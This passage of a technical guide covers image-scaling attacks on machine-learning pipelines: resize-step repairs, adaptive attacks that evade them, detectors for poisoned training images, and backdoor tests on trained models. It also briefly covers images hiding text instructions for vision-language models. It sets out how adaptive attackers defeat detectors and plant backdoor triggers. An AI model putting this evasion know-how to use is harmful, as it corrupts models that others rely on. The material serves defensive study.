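| Bicubic | 100% | 99.2–99.4% | 91.4–91.7% | 92.0–93.4% |

The ranges cover OpenCV and TensorFlow, plus Pillow for nearest-neighbour scaling. The median filter barely reduces accuracy. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the random filter changes about one in ten predictions even on unattacked images. It can also give a different result each time it processes the same file, which makes a training run harder to reproduce.

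The random filter's advantage is speed. At a ratio of 8 and an output of 224 by 224 pixels, nearest-neighbour scaling samples 50,176 pixels. For each one, the median filter examines 252 neighbours, or about 12.6 million values per colour channel in total, while the random filter picks only one neighbour. Doubling both sides of the source image quadruples the median filter's work but leaves the random filter's unchanged.

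Quiring and colleagues measured average run times over 2,000 images on an Intel server processor. Area scaling and both filters took notably longer than nearest-neighbour scaling alone, but the filters were still almost ten times as fast as one pass through the VGG19 network. The filters would probably take a larger share of the total time if the network ran on a graphics processor instead.

### Attacks designed for the filters

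An adaptive attacker has to change the neighbouring pixels too, so that the filter returns the planted value. Quiring and colleagues tested such an attack on the median filter, and proved that it makes the fewest possible changes when windows do not overlap. The filter withstood the attack until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, although some images succeeded at 20%. The random filter required more changes, because the planted value has to be common enough for a random pick to select it.

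Both attacks were noticeable. At 20% the file was already a visible mixture of both pictures. In a viewer study of the attack on the median filter, participants noticed the hidden picture in the vast majority of cases, and most of the other images were too distorted to recognise.

### Choosing a repair

Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling where its equal weighting of pixels does not harm later steps. They recommend a filter where the system must keep its old scaling method or recover the correct prediction from a manipulated image. The random filter suits systems that need speed and can accept some loss of quality.

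For a new training run, area scaling is the simpler choice. Smoothed bilinear scaling, such as Pillow's, is an alternative. A filter makes more sense in front of a model that the owner cannot retrain.

Because a later step cannot bring back a picture that an earlier one has replaced, the repair belongs at the first exposed resize step.

The earlier test with eight striped images is misleading after a repair with the median filter. When applied before nearest-neighbour scaling, the filter turns all eight images black because it treats a line one pixel wide as an outlier. It can also erase very thin detail in ordinary pictures for the same reason.

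### Does repair stop every variant?

Quiring and colleagues write that their defence protects against "all possible attack variants". In their appendix, however, they explain that they could not derive a general limit on the number of changes an attacker needs, because that number depends on the two pictures.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz tested the claim with an attacker who hides the small changes of an adversarial example instead of another picture. The attack targets the resize step and the classifier together, placing the changes where the resize step will pick them up. The attacker sees only the model's final answer and improves the image through repeated queries.

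The researchers shrank images from 672 to 224 pixels with OpenCV's bilinear method. The ratio is 3, at which this method copies single pixels, so the unprotected step was as weak as possible. They adapted two standard attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. The table gives the success rates after 20,000 queries, with the same limit on the average change per pixel in every row:

| What the attacker targeted | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
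|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with small images | 53.0% | 51.6% |
| Unprotected resize and model | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Resize with median filter, and model | 67.0% | 59.4% |

The median filter removed most but not all of the attacker's advantage, because an attacker can shift the median slightly by changing very few pixels. For example, a window with the values 190, 193, 196, 198, 200, 202, 204, 207 and 210 has a median of 200. To lower the median to 40, the attacker has to change five values by at least 150 levels each, but to lower it to 198, the attacker only has to change the 200 to 198. Quiring and colleagues had tested only large changes, because they hid whole pictures.

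The random filter, area scaling and Pillow's bilinear method all withstood the joint attack, even when the attacker knew everything about the model. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz show that the random filter behaves like area scaling on average, since it is equally likely to pick any pixel in a window. These defenses only remove the advantage an attacker gains from scaling, and the model remains open to ordinary adversarial examples. The researchers advise against add-on filters in general and prefer scaling methods that are safe by design.

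The joint attack causes errors in a model that is already trained. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz did not train a model on manipulated images, so their results do not show that poisoned images can get past a median filter. A faint overlay might exploit the same weakness, especially in detailed areas where neighbouring pixel values already vary. But a poisoning attacker usually hides an image prepared in advance and cannot refine it by querying the model, which has not been trained yet. When the researchers hid an adversarial example prepared in advance, it did much worse against the median filter than the joint attack.

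Two other attacks also show the limits of these repairs. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) manipulates the unprocessed data from a camera sensor so that the hidden picture appears after conversion and scaling. Ordinary average and median filters cut the attack's success rate to zero, though the paper calls them "not necessarily reliable". Zhao and colleagues generated pictures containing text that becomes readable when the pictures are shrunk, and found that defences gave almost no protection. Their attack succeeded on 68% of 100 test images without a defence and on 67% with area scaling, and a 3-by-3-pixel median filter did not reliably help either. Averaging preserves the text because it is part of the whole picture.

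### What remains of a hidden trigger

Repairing the resize step before training keeps a hidden picture from reaching the model at full strength, but area scaling still leaves a faint trace. If an attacker prepared a file for a bilinear kernel at a ratio of 8, the trigger occupies 4 of every 64 pixels. Area scaling averages all 64, which leaves 4 / 64 = 6.25% of the trigger's contrast, or at most 16 of 255 grey levels.

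The trace is larger at lower ratios. The following values are arithmetic for plain areas, not measurements:

| Resize step before the repair | Share of contrast left | Largest possible trace | Black square on a value of 200 | Overlay that darkened 200 to 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, ratio 8 | 1.6% | 4 levels | 3.1 levels | 0.6 levels |
| Bilinear, ratio 8 | 6.25% | 16 levels | 12.5 levels | 2.3 levels |
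| Nearest-neighbour, ratio 4 | 6.25% | 16 levels | 12.5 levels | 2.3 levels |
| Bilinear, ratio 4 | 25% | 64 levels | 50 levels | 9 levels |

Smoothed bilinear scaling, such as Pillow's, leaves about as much trace of the attack as area scaling does. The median filter leaves less because it discards the sampled pixels. It removes the trace entirely in plain parts of the image, unless the attacker also changed the neighbouring pixels.

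### Can a network learn from the trace?

A network might detect a difference of 12 levels that a person would hardly notice. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) weakened a black-and-white corner pattern of 3 by 3 pixels by making the existing pixels lighter or darker by a fixed amount instead of replacing them, with examples at 16, 32 and 64 levels. They describe the weakened trigger as less visible but still learnable. They also note that an attacker can raise the success rate by training with a faint trigger and later presenting a strong one. This matches the most worrying case after a repair, in which the training images contain only a trace of the trigger but someone later puts a full-strength sticker on a road sign.

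A weaker trigger in training does not always mean a weaker backdoor, either. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. They varied the trigger's strength in training and kept it fixed in testing. The success rate rose with the training strength up to a peak and then fell. For a simple linear classifier on idealised data, they derived this approximate formula:

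h(α) = A · α / (B + C · α²)

Here α is the strength of the trigger in training, and h measures how strongly the trained classifier responds to it. A, B and C are constants that depend on the data and the share of poisoned images. When α is small, the response is proportional to it. When α is large, the poisoned images are so easy to classify that training does little to strengthen the response further.

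When one-sixteenth (6.25%) of the trigger remains, the formula gives very different results depending on the trigger's original strength. If the original had the best possible strength, the response falls by about 88%. If the original had four times the best strength, the trace has a quarter of the best strength, and the response is exactly the same as before. These calculations apply to the linear model and do not predict how a deep network behaves, but they show that reducing a trigger to 6.25% does not prove that the image is safe.

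No published experiment appears to have trained a network on scaling-attack images after repairing them. The evidence suggests that a network could plausibly learn the trigger near 16 levels, particularly when many images share the same trigger and wrong label, but gives little reason to expect this at one or two levels. To find out, an owner can put a harmless test trigger into a copy of the dataset, apply the repair, train a model and measure how it responds to the visible trigger.

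### Wrong labels and no alarm

The effect of a repair on training data also depends on what the attacker did with the labels:

| Attack | What the model receives after the repair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger with a changed label | A truck, perhaps with a faint square | "Bird", still wrong |
| Hidden overlay | A cat with an even fainter dog | "Cat", correct |
| Replaced picture | The administrator, with a faint trace of another face | The administrator, correct |
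| Object detection | The scene without the T-shirt wearer, apart from a faint trace | Boxes, correct |

Where the label fits the full-size picture, the repair removes most of the poison because the model trains on the picture that the annotator saw. The remaining trace probably has little effect in these cases. Turner and colleagues found that a standard backdoor attack largely failed when they used only correctly labelled images, because the network could recognise the pictures without the trigger. Even with 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. Reif's traffic-sign test shows that correctly labelled triggers can work, but those triggers reached the model at full strength.

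Repairing the images does not correct labels that the attacker changed, as Reif pointed out. In Quiring and Rieck's backdoor experiment, 2,000 of 40,000 training images would still have the wrong label after a perfect repair, so someone has to find these files separately.

Repairing the resize step also does not reveal whether an attack took place. Quiring and Rieck distinguish prevention, which blocks an attack, from detection, which reveals it. After a switch to area scaling, training may run normally on a dataset that an insider has manipulated, and the insider can try another method that does not rely on scaling. The owner should therefore keep the original files and a record of the old resize settings, because a search for manipulated images needs both.

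Nor does a repair remove a backdoor from a model that is already trained, so the owner has to check such models separately.

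## Searching a dataset for manipulated images

To check a dataset for tampering, its owner needs a detector, a program that examines each file for signs of a scaling attack. Published detectors check one of three things: how much an image changes when software shrinks and re-enlarges it, whether its frequency spectrum has peaks at regular intervals, or how much it changes when a filter replaces the sampled pixels.

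These detectors work without the trained model, but the best ones need the resize method and output size that the attacker prepared the file for. The owner should therefore run them on the original files with the old resize settings, once for each exposed size in the pipeline.

### Shrink, enlarge and compare

When software shrinks an ordinary photograph and enlarges it again, the result is blurred but shows the same scene, whereas an attack image turns into the hidden picture. The attack row of 12 pixels from the earlier example shrinks to 40, 120 and 90. Repeating each value four times restores the original length, but the PSNR between the result and the attack row is only 7.7 dB. The same procedure gives 41.5 dB for the unmodified source row.

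The test has four steps:

1. Shrink the image with the pipeline's own resize method.
2. Enlarge the result to the original size.
3. Calculate the PSNR between this version and the original file.
4. Flag the file if the PSNR is below a threshold chosen on clean images.

Xiao and colleagues, who proposed the approach in 2019, compared the two versions less directly. Their histogram test converts both to grey and counts how many pixels have each of the 256 brightness values. With v₁ and v₂ for the two lists of counts, the score is:

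cos(v₁, v₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ · ‖v₂‖)

A score of 1 means that both versions contain the same mix of brightness values, and a low score suggests an attack. The colour-scattering test uses the same formula, but it records how far the pixels of each brightness value are, on average, from the centre of the image. Both tests discard most of the information about where the pixels are, so a photograph and its mirror image would match perfectly in either test, whereas PSNR would show that they differ.

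*Decamouflage* recommends the mean squared difference for this comparison and advises against PSNR, because the PSNR values of clean and attack images overlapped heavily. Quiring and colleagues dispute this in their 2023 detection paper. PSNR is calculated from the mean squared difference, so any threshold on one has an equivalent on the other. For example, the *Decamouflage* threshold of 1,714.96 corresponds to a PSNR of 15.8 dB. Quiring and colleagues found that the two measures performed identically in their own tests, and they suspect a programming error in the earlier work.

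### Regular peaks in the frequency spectrum

A resize step samples pixels at regular intervals, so the attacker's edits are regularly spaced too. A Fourier transform makes this repetition visible. It expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and the frequency spectrum gives the strength of each wave. For the row of 12 pixels, the calculated strengths are:

| Repeats across the row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
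|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source row | 4 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Attack row | 75 | 70 | **352** | 65 | 71 | **352** |

The attacker edited every fourth pixel, so the pattern repeats three times in 12 pixels. The peaks therefore appear at three repeats and at six, a multiple of three.

In a full image, the peaks form a grid. Quiring and colleagues derive their positions as:

(cₘ + k₁ · m′, cₙ + k₂ · n′)

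Here (cₘ, cₙ) is the centre of the spectrum, m′ and n′ are the height and width of the resized image, and k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers between −β/2 and β/2. For an image shrunk from 1,792 by 1,792 pixels to 224 by 224, the grid has a point every 224 positions, which gives 63 expected peaks besides the centre. Detectors ignore the centre because it represents average brightness and is strong in every image.

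Quiring and colleagues built two tests on this formula. The peak-distance test works as follows:

1. Calculate the spectrum and divide it into sections, one around each expected peak.
2. Find the strongest point in each section.
3. Measure its distance from the expected position.
4. Average the distances, and flag the file if the average is small.

The peak-spectrum test instead averages the strength in a small window around each expected peak and ranks that average against the whole spectrum. A high rank suggests an attack.

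The spectrum test in *Decamouflage* keeps only the low frequencies, counts the bright points and flags any image with two or more, without checking whether they are at the expected positions. Ordinary photographs can also have several bright points. Quiring and colleagues show one in which the regular bars of a car's radiator grille produce them.

Knowing the expected positions avoids many such mistakes, but probably not all. JPEG's blocks can leave traces every eight pixels. At a scaling ratio of exactly 8, these traces would fall where a scaling attack produces peaks, so an owner whose files have that ratio should choose the threshold using clean JPEG files of the same size and quality.

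### Clean the sampled pixels and compare

The filters that repair a resize step can also detect attack images. The median filter changes an ordinary photograph little, but it removes the attacker's edits from an attack image. The dataset's owner compares each file before and after filtering and flags it if the two versions differ too much.

The comparison works best with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines brightness, contrast and structure:

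SSIM(A, B) = [(2μ_A μ_B + c₁)(2σ_AB + c₂)] / [(μ_A² + μ_B² + c₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂)]

For images A and B, μ is the average brightness, σ² is the variance, and σ_AB measures how closely the two vary together. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

*Decamouflage* describes a simpler filter test that replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby, which tends to bring out the hidden picture. The test treats all pixels alike, even though resizing uses only some of them.

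Comparing whole images can miss a small trigger. Quiring and colleagues used a black square of 225 pixels, which covers 0.45% of a 224 by 224 image. If the pixels it covers have a value of 200, the square adds about 179 to the mean squared difference in the shrink-and-enlarge test. In *Decamouflage*, this difference averaged 218.6 for clean photographs, with a standard deviation of 217.6. The square's contribution is therefore within the normal variation between photographs.

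Dividing the image into patches makes a local change easier to find. The targeted patch-clean test has four steps:

1. Apply the median filter to a copy of the file.
2. Divide the file and the copy into matching, overlapping patches.
3. In each patch, compare only the sampled pixels, and note the difference that 60% of them do not exceed.
4. Subtract the average of these values from the largest one, and flag the file if the result is high.

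A related patch-clean test shrinks the file and the filtered copy first. It then calculates the PSNR for each patch and flags the image if the worst patch matches much less closely than the average one.

### The first tests

Quiring and Rieck tried the histogram and colour-scattering tests on their own poisoned images in 2020. They set both to allow false alarms on 1% of clean images. The histogram test caught 94.5% of the images with a faint picture blended in, and colour scattering caught 48.2%. Neither test could reliably detect the small black square, because an image that contained it still looked much the same after shrinking and enlarging.

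*Decamouflage* reports much better results for its own three detectors. The researchers chose the thresholds on one image collection and tested them on another, using 1,000 clean images and 1,000 attack images. They first set the thresholds using both clean and attack images, then repeated the test with thresholds for which they mostly used only clean images, which is more realistic for an owner who has no examples of the attack.

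| Test | Accuracy, thresholds from both kinds | Accuracy, thresholds from clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink, enlarge, mean squared difference | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Darkest-pixel filter, SSIM | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Bright points in the spectrum | 98.9% | 98.9% (fixed threshold) |
| Majority vote of all three methods | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The detectors took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer, so the slowest would finish 100,000 images in about five hours. The researchers also submitted attack images that the detectors had missed to three cloud services, which in most cases did not recognise the hidden picture.

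All the attack images in these experiments hid a whole picture, so the results do not show how well *Decamouflage* finds small triggers, which the two older tests had failed to detect.

### The 2023 comparison

Quiring and colleagues compared the older detectors with their own on larger and more varied photographs. They paired 1,000 source images from ImageNet with unrelated target images at varying scaling ratios and kept 585 successful attack images for each resize method. They used another 585 ImageNet photographs as clean examples. The tests covered nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour scaling in Pillow.

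The researchers used half of the images to set each threshold, aiming for 1% false positives, and the other half to test it. They ran three versions of the attack: a whole hidden picture, a picture blended in at 30% opacity, and a small black square. They also confirmed that the hidden square could implant a backdoor. After they adapted a VGG19 network with 350 poisoned photographs and 2,000 clean ones, the network's top five predictions included the attacker's class for 75.7% of new images with the square.

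The table gives accuracy, the share of clean and attack images that a test classified correctly:

| Test | Whole picture | 30% blend | Small black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.0% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Median filter, SSIM | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Shrink and enlarge, histogram | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
| Shrink and enlarge, PSNR | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |
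| Targeted patch-clean | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
| Patch-clean | 50.0% | 60% or less | 75.7% |
| Shrink and enlarge, colour scattering | 55.9% | 60% or less | 51.6% |
| *Decamouflage* spectrum test | 50.0% | 60% or less | 50.0% |

*Decamouflage* reported an accuracy of 98.9% for its spectrum test, but when Quiring and colleagues ran the test on equal numbers of clean and attack images, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. They attribute the drop to natural peaks in the spectra of ordinary photographs. However, the test raised no false alarms, so an accuracy of 50% means it flagged no attack images, which suggests a different problem. When the researchers adjusted the test's threshold to their data, its accuracy on whole pictures rose to 76.7%.

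For small triggers, the results depended on the pattern. Peak spectrum scored 93.0% on a black circle, which was larger than the square, but only 78.8% on a rainbow-coloured box. Apart from a small contribution from the source row, the height of each peak in the row of 12 pixels is the sum of the attacker's changes (160 + 78 + 109 = 347). Darkening every edited pixel therefore produces a strong peak, while darker and lighter edits partly cancel each other out. The trigger used to set the threshold made almost no difference, so an owner does not have to guess the attacker's pattern.

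The resize method also affected the results. With nearest-neighbour scaling in TensorFlow, the targeted patch-clean test scored 86.2% on the black square and peak spectrum scored 84.8%. With bicubic scaling, peak spectrum rose to 93.5% and the patch-clean test fell to 62.0%. Bicubic scaling uses a wider kernel, so the attacker has to edit more pixels. This strengthens the peaks but leaves fewer clean neighbouring pixels for the filter to use.

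### From accuracy to images found

An accuracy of 89.8% does not mean that the test finds 89.8% of the poisoned images. Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of two rates, the share of attack images it flags and the share of clean images it passes. The detection rate is therefore:

detection rate = 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate

For peak spectrum, this gives 2 × 0.8981 − 1 + 0.0107 = 0.807, or about 81%. The same calculation gives about 63% for peak distance, 54% for targeted patch-clean and 53% for patch-clean. According to the 2023 paper's summary, the patch methods detect at least three in four attacks, but that figure is their accuracy.

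A real dataset also contains far fewer manipulated images than clean ones. Suppose 500 of 100,000 images contain a hidden trigger like the black square. Peak spectrum would flag about 403 of them, along with 1.07% of the 99,500 clean images, or about 1,065. Only 27% of the flagged images would be manipulated, and about 100 manipulated images would remain in the dataset.

Quiring and colleagues also combined several tests. The table applies their results to the same dataset:

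| Rule for flagging a file | Poisoned files found | False alarms | Poisoned files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum alone | 403 | 1,065 | 97 |
| Peak spectrum or targeted patch-clean | 430 | 1,990 | 70 |
| Any of the four best tests | 435 | 4,856 | 65 |
| Majority of the four best tests | 364 | 0 | 136 |

The zero in the last row is uncertain because the study had only about 290 clean test images. Finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would mean roughly 1,000 false alarms in this dataset.

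The combination in the second row is not much better than peak spectrum either. With a looser threshold, peak spectrum alone reached nearly the same accuracy at a similar false-positive rate. The main reason to combine tests is to make evasion harder.

As poisoning becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged files. With 50 poisoned files instead of 500, peak spectrum would find about 40 and still raise about 1,070 false alarms, so only one in 28 flagged files would be manipulated. In a web collection of 10 billion images, the method would flag more than 100 million clean files.

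### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker can design images to evade a particular detector. In 2020, Quiring and Rieck made blended images whose histograms stayed similar after shrinking and enlarging. The detection rates of both the histogram and colour-scattering tests dropped significantly, while the poisoning worked almost as well as before.

The frequency tests, which were the best against ordinary attacks, also failed against attackers who adapted to them. For small triggers, the strongest such attack cut peak spectrum's accuracy from 87.1% to 33.1%. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about two attack images for every clean one, so an accuracy of 33% means the detector missed nearly every attack. The backdoor still worked as often as before, and the attack images matched their sources with an average PSNR of 32.8 dB, well above the level for a strong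 match. Quiring and colleagues suggest that a defender could reverse the threshold in such a case, but this would also flag about 99% of clean images.

The attacker had to give up more when hiding a whole picture. The strongest attack on peak spectrum again avoided detection almost completely, but the hidden picture produced the intended prediction in only 72.6% of cases. The average PSNR fell from 23.5 to 17.0 dB, and the images lost brightness and contrast. Peak distance was easier to evade. One attack cut its detection accuracy to 50.3% while the hidden picture still worked 97.7% of the time, though the average PSNR was only 18.2 dB.

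Quiring and colleagues expect that comparing an image pixel by pixel with a copy that has been shrunk and enlarged again will withstand adaptive attacks. Enlarging usually uses each pixel of the small image several times, so a picture that appears after shrinking must still be there after enlarging. They confirmed this behaviour in the code of OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow, but did not test an attack designed to defeat the comparison. They trust the cleaning test because it uses a median filter, which resists large changes better than small ones, so their argument is weaker for faint overlays. An attacker might also evade the patch tests by spreading a trigger over several patches, but Quiring and colleagues did not try this.

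JPEG compression can also weaken detection. Judging by the accuracies, peak spectrum's detection rate for a small trigger fell to about 78% at quality 90 and 57% at quality 50, so a search of heavily compressed files will miss more triggers. Compression is also not a substitute for a safe resize step. At quality 50, it reduced the success rate of attacks that hide a whole picture from 100% to 24.3%, but backdoors with a small trigger still worked 74.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% without compression.

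### Detectors for hidden text

Some researchers have more recently looked for hidden instructions rather than triggers. In 2025, Zeeshan suggested comparing an image at several sizes as a possible defence for vision-language models. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that does this, ScaleGuard, in 2026. It uses a model to read the text in a 512-pixel version of the image and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text that is absent from the 512-pixel version consistently appears in the smaller ones.

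In a test, ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 attack images and none of 70 clean ones. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attackers adapted to it, ScaleGuard rejected only 11 of 40 attack images but still reduced the attack's success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%.

ScaleGuard suits assistants that read images submitted by users. It would not detect a coloured square or a replaced face, because neither contains text. A model must also read each image ten times, which would take a lot of computation for a large training set.

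### Which tests to run

No detector works well against every kind of attack, so the choice depends on what the attacker may have hidden and how much the attacker knew:

| Hidden change | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker adapts to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | Several tests find nearly all | PSNR and the median filter should still find it |
| Faint overlay | Frequency tests find nearly all | The median filter may find it, but this is untested |
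| Small trigger | Peak spectrum finds up to about 81–87%, fewer for mixed colours | No test is known to be reliable |

A reasonable search combines four tests: peak spectrum, the median filter with SSIM, shrink-and-enlarge with PSNR, and targeted patch-clean. Peak spectrum covers the widest range of ordinary attacks. The median filter and shrink-and-enlarge tests make it harder for an attacker to hide a whole picture from an owner who runs all four, and targeted patch-clean gives the owner a second chance of finding a small trigger.

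The owner should set each threshold on trusted images similar to the dataset's in kind, size and compression. *Decamouflage* suggests using about 1,000 images produced in-house. Images from the suspect dataset are a poor choice because some may already be manipulated. If each of the four tests allows 1% false positives, together they could flag up to 4% of clean images.

Reviewers should start with the files that several tests flag. They should also look at files that only the patch test flags, since the other tests might miss a small trigger from an adaptive attacker.

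### Reviewing flagged images

Looking at full-size images is not enough to find the manipulated ones. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly (2024) surveyed people who had seen the results of a model damaged by a scaling attack. Even after learning about the attack, they could not reliably tell manipulated images from clean ones.

A reviewer should shrink each flagged file twice, once with the vulnerable resize method and once with area scaling, and enlarge both results for viewing. The two versions of a clean photograph should differ only in sharpness and fine detail. A different face, a faint second picture or a patch that appears in only one version is strong evidence of an attack. Subtracting one version from the other and increasing the contrast of the result makes faint overlays easier to see.

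The reviewer should then compare the label with both versions. If the label fits only the area-scaled version, the attacker has probably replaced the whole picture. If it fits neither, the attacker may have changed the label as well.

The dataset's owner should remove confirmed files from training but keep them as evidence, along with their labels, upload dates and sources. Quiring and colleagues say one reason to detect attacks, and not just prevent them, is to be able to track down the attacker. The owner should also inspect other files from the same supplier and in the same class, including those that no test flagged.

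This wider check matters because the missed files may be enough to implant a backdoor. In the example with 500 poisoned images, about 100, or 0.1% of the dataset, would remain after a search with peak spectrum. Ma and colleagues needed to poison only 0.14% of a dataset to make one object detector miss most people in the blue T-shirt. If a supplier has provided several confirmed attack images, leaving out everything from that supplier is safer than deleting only the flagged files.

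A search that finds nothing does not prove that the dataset is clean, so the owner should still repair the resize step before training.

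## Testing the trained model for a backdoor

A search of the dataset can miss enough poisoned files to implant a backdoor, so anyone who has already trained a model on suspect images should test the model too. Image scaling can hide the trigger from a test that uses the full-size files or resizes them differently, but it does not hide the backdoor from a test that uses the same resized images as the model.

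### Which version of the image to test

The network trains on the resized images, which are almost the same whether the attacker hid the trigger or left it visible. It should therefore learn the same backdoor in both cases, apart from the usual variation between training runs, as the equal success rates in Quiring and Rieck's experiment suggest.

The outcome of a test depends on which version of the image it uses:

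| Version of the image | What it contains | Does scaling hide the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size file | The source image | Yes |
| Copy resized by another method or to another size | The source image, perhaps with a faint trace of the trigger | Usually |
| Exact input the model received | The target image, with the trigger in plain view | No |

According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), anyone who checks the training set before scaling will miss the trigger. Quiring and Rieck write that direct defences against poisoning would have to be applied after downscaling, but they studied only defences against the scaling attack itself.

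The second case is an easy mistake to make. If the training program resized images with OpenCV's bilinear method and a separate test script resizes the same files with Pillow, the script smooths away most of the hidden trigger. The safest approach is to save the arrays that the original program passes to the model and test the model on those.

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model. For each class t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. With m for a mask that sets where the patch goes and how opaque it is, and p for the patch's colours, it minimises this sum over a set of clean images x:

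loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the model f assigns the patched images to class t. The second term, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of the mask values and measures the patch's size, and λ sets the balance between the two. In an unpoisoned model, every class should need a fairly large patch. A backdoor creates a shortcut to one class, so that class needs a much smaller patch.

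To decide whether a patch is unusually small, the program calculates an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. Suppose nine classes need patches of 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 75, 78 and 80 pixels, and the tenth needs only 12. The median is 71 and the MAD is 6, so the tenth class has an index of 59 / 8.9 = 6.6. The next smallest patch has an index of 1.2. The usual threshold is 2, so the program flags only the tenth class.

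Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger at the model's input size, using only the model and some clean images. It doesn't use the poisoned files, so hiding the trigger in them doesn't affect the search. A small black square that works on every image is also the kind of trigger it should find most easily.

Other backdoors are harder to find, with or without scaling. According to *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023), the trigger-reconstruction method assumes that the trigger sends all images to the attacker's class. The sunglasses backdoor that Wang and colleagues built for one particular person does not fit this assumption. The overlay attack makes the model misread one chosen photograph, so it has no trigger to reconstruct.

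### STRIP

STRIP checks one submitted image at a time. It mixes the image with a series of clean images and records the model's prediction for each mixture. The predictions for an ordinary image vary with the clean image mixed in, but if the submitted image contains a trigger, the model keeps predicting the attacker's class.

The program measures this with entropy, which is low when the model is sure of its answer:

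H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. If a ten-class model gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally, the entropy is 0.11. If it gives three classes 50%, 30% and 20%, the entropy is 1.49. STRIP averages the entropy over all the mixtures and flags the image if the average is unusually low.

It might seem that mixing full-size files would disturb a hidden trigger, but common resize methods are linear. With A for the submitted image, B for a clean image of the same size, and a and b for their shares in the mixture:

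scale(a·A + b·B) = L·(a·A + b·B)·R = a·scale(A) + b·scale(B)

The order of mixing and resizing therefore does not matter. The 12-pixel attack row from the earlier example shrinks to 40, 120 and 90. Mixing these values equally with a plain grey of 100 gives 70, 110 and 95. Mixing the full row with the same grey first and then copying pixels 1, 5 and 9 gives the same three values.

Rounding to whole numbers can change the result by a level or two. Clipping, which limits values to the range from 0 to 255, can matter more if the program adds the images instead of averaging them. Suppose area scaling averages two pixels with values of 200 and 0, and the program adds 100 to each. Adding first gives 255 (clipped from 300) and 100, which average 177.5. Resizing first gives an average of 100, and adding 100 makes it 200. Bicubic and Lanczos scaling can also produce values outside the range, because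 some of their weights are negative.

STRIP can therefore mix full-size files or resized images, as long as the mixture goes through the pipeline's own resize step. Either way, the hidden trigger reaches the model as a visible one would. The equation does not hold if the two files differ in size, because L and R depend on the size. A program that first resizes the submitted file to match the clean one may destroy the trigger and wrongly pass the file. The equation also does not hold for a pipeline with a median filter, because that filter is not linear.

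### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two other methods look for odd groups among training images that share a label. Both pass these images through the trained model and record the activations in one of its last layers. An image of a truck with a black square and the label "bird" may get the same prediction as a real bird, but it usually produces different activations.

Activation clustering reduces the activations to a few dimensions and divides the images into two groups. A small, clearly separate group is suspicious. The spectral signatures method instead scores each image:

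score(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)²

Here h(x) is the image's activations, h̄ is the average for the class, and v is the direction in which the activations vary most. The owner removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model. This requires estimating how many images the attacker poisoned, which the owner rarely knows.

Both methods work best when poison makes up a small part of the class. Suppose the clean and poisoned images form two tight groups, and q is the share of poisoned ones. The average lies closer to the larger group, and a poisoned image scores ((1 − q) / q)² times as high as a clean one:

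| Poisoned share of the class | Score of a poisoned image, relative to a clean one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 361 |
| One-third | 4 |
| Half | 1 |
| Two-thirds | 0.25 |

In Quiring and Rieck's experiment, about a third of the target class was poisoned, so the scores could still separate poisoned images from clean ones. In Wang and colleagues' main face experiment, 59 of the target's 90 photographs served as disguises. If these replaced the originals, the clean photographs would have the higher scores, and the owner would delete them instead of the poisoned ones. Activation clustering could also lead the owner to delete the clean photographs, because they would form the smaller group.

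Both methods need the training files, so the choice of resize matters. If the owner uses a safe resize instead of the original one, the truck appears without its square. It may still stand out among the birds because its label is wrong. But in the face-recognition example from *Decamouflage*, the safe resize shows the administrator, labeled with the administrator's own name, so nothing looks odd. Using the wrong resize is therefore most misleading when the labels match the full-size pictures.

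With the original resize, these files should be no harder to find than ordinary mislabelled ones, because their labels no longer fit the pictures.

### The one test on poison hidden by scaling

No published study appears to have run any of these four methods on poison hidden by image scaling. Besides Quiring and Rieck, Reif and colleagues tried only frequency analysis of the images. *TransCAB* tested only detectors that examine image files, and explains that existing model-level defences are overwhelmingly for classification and do not transfer directly to object detectors.

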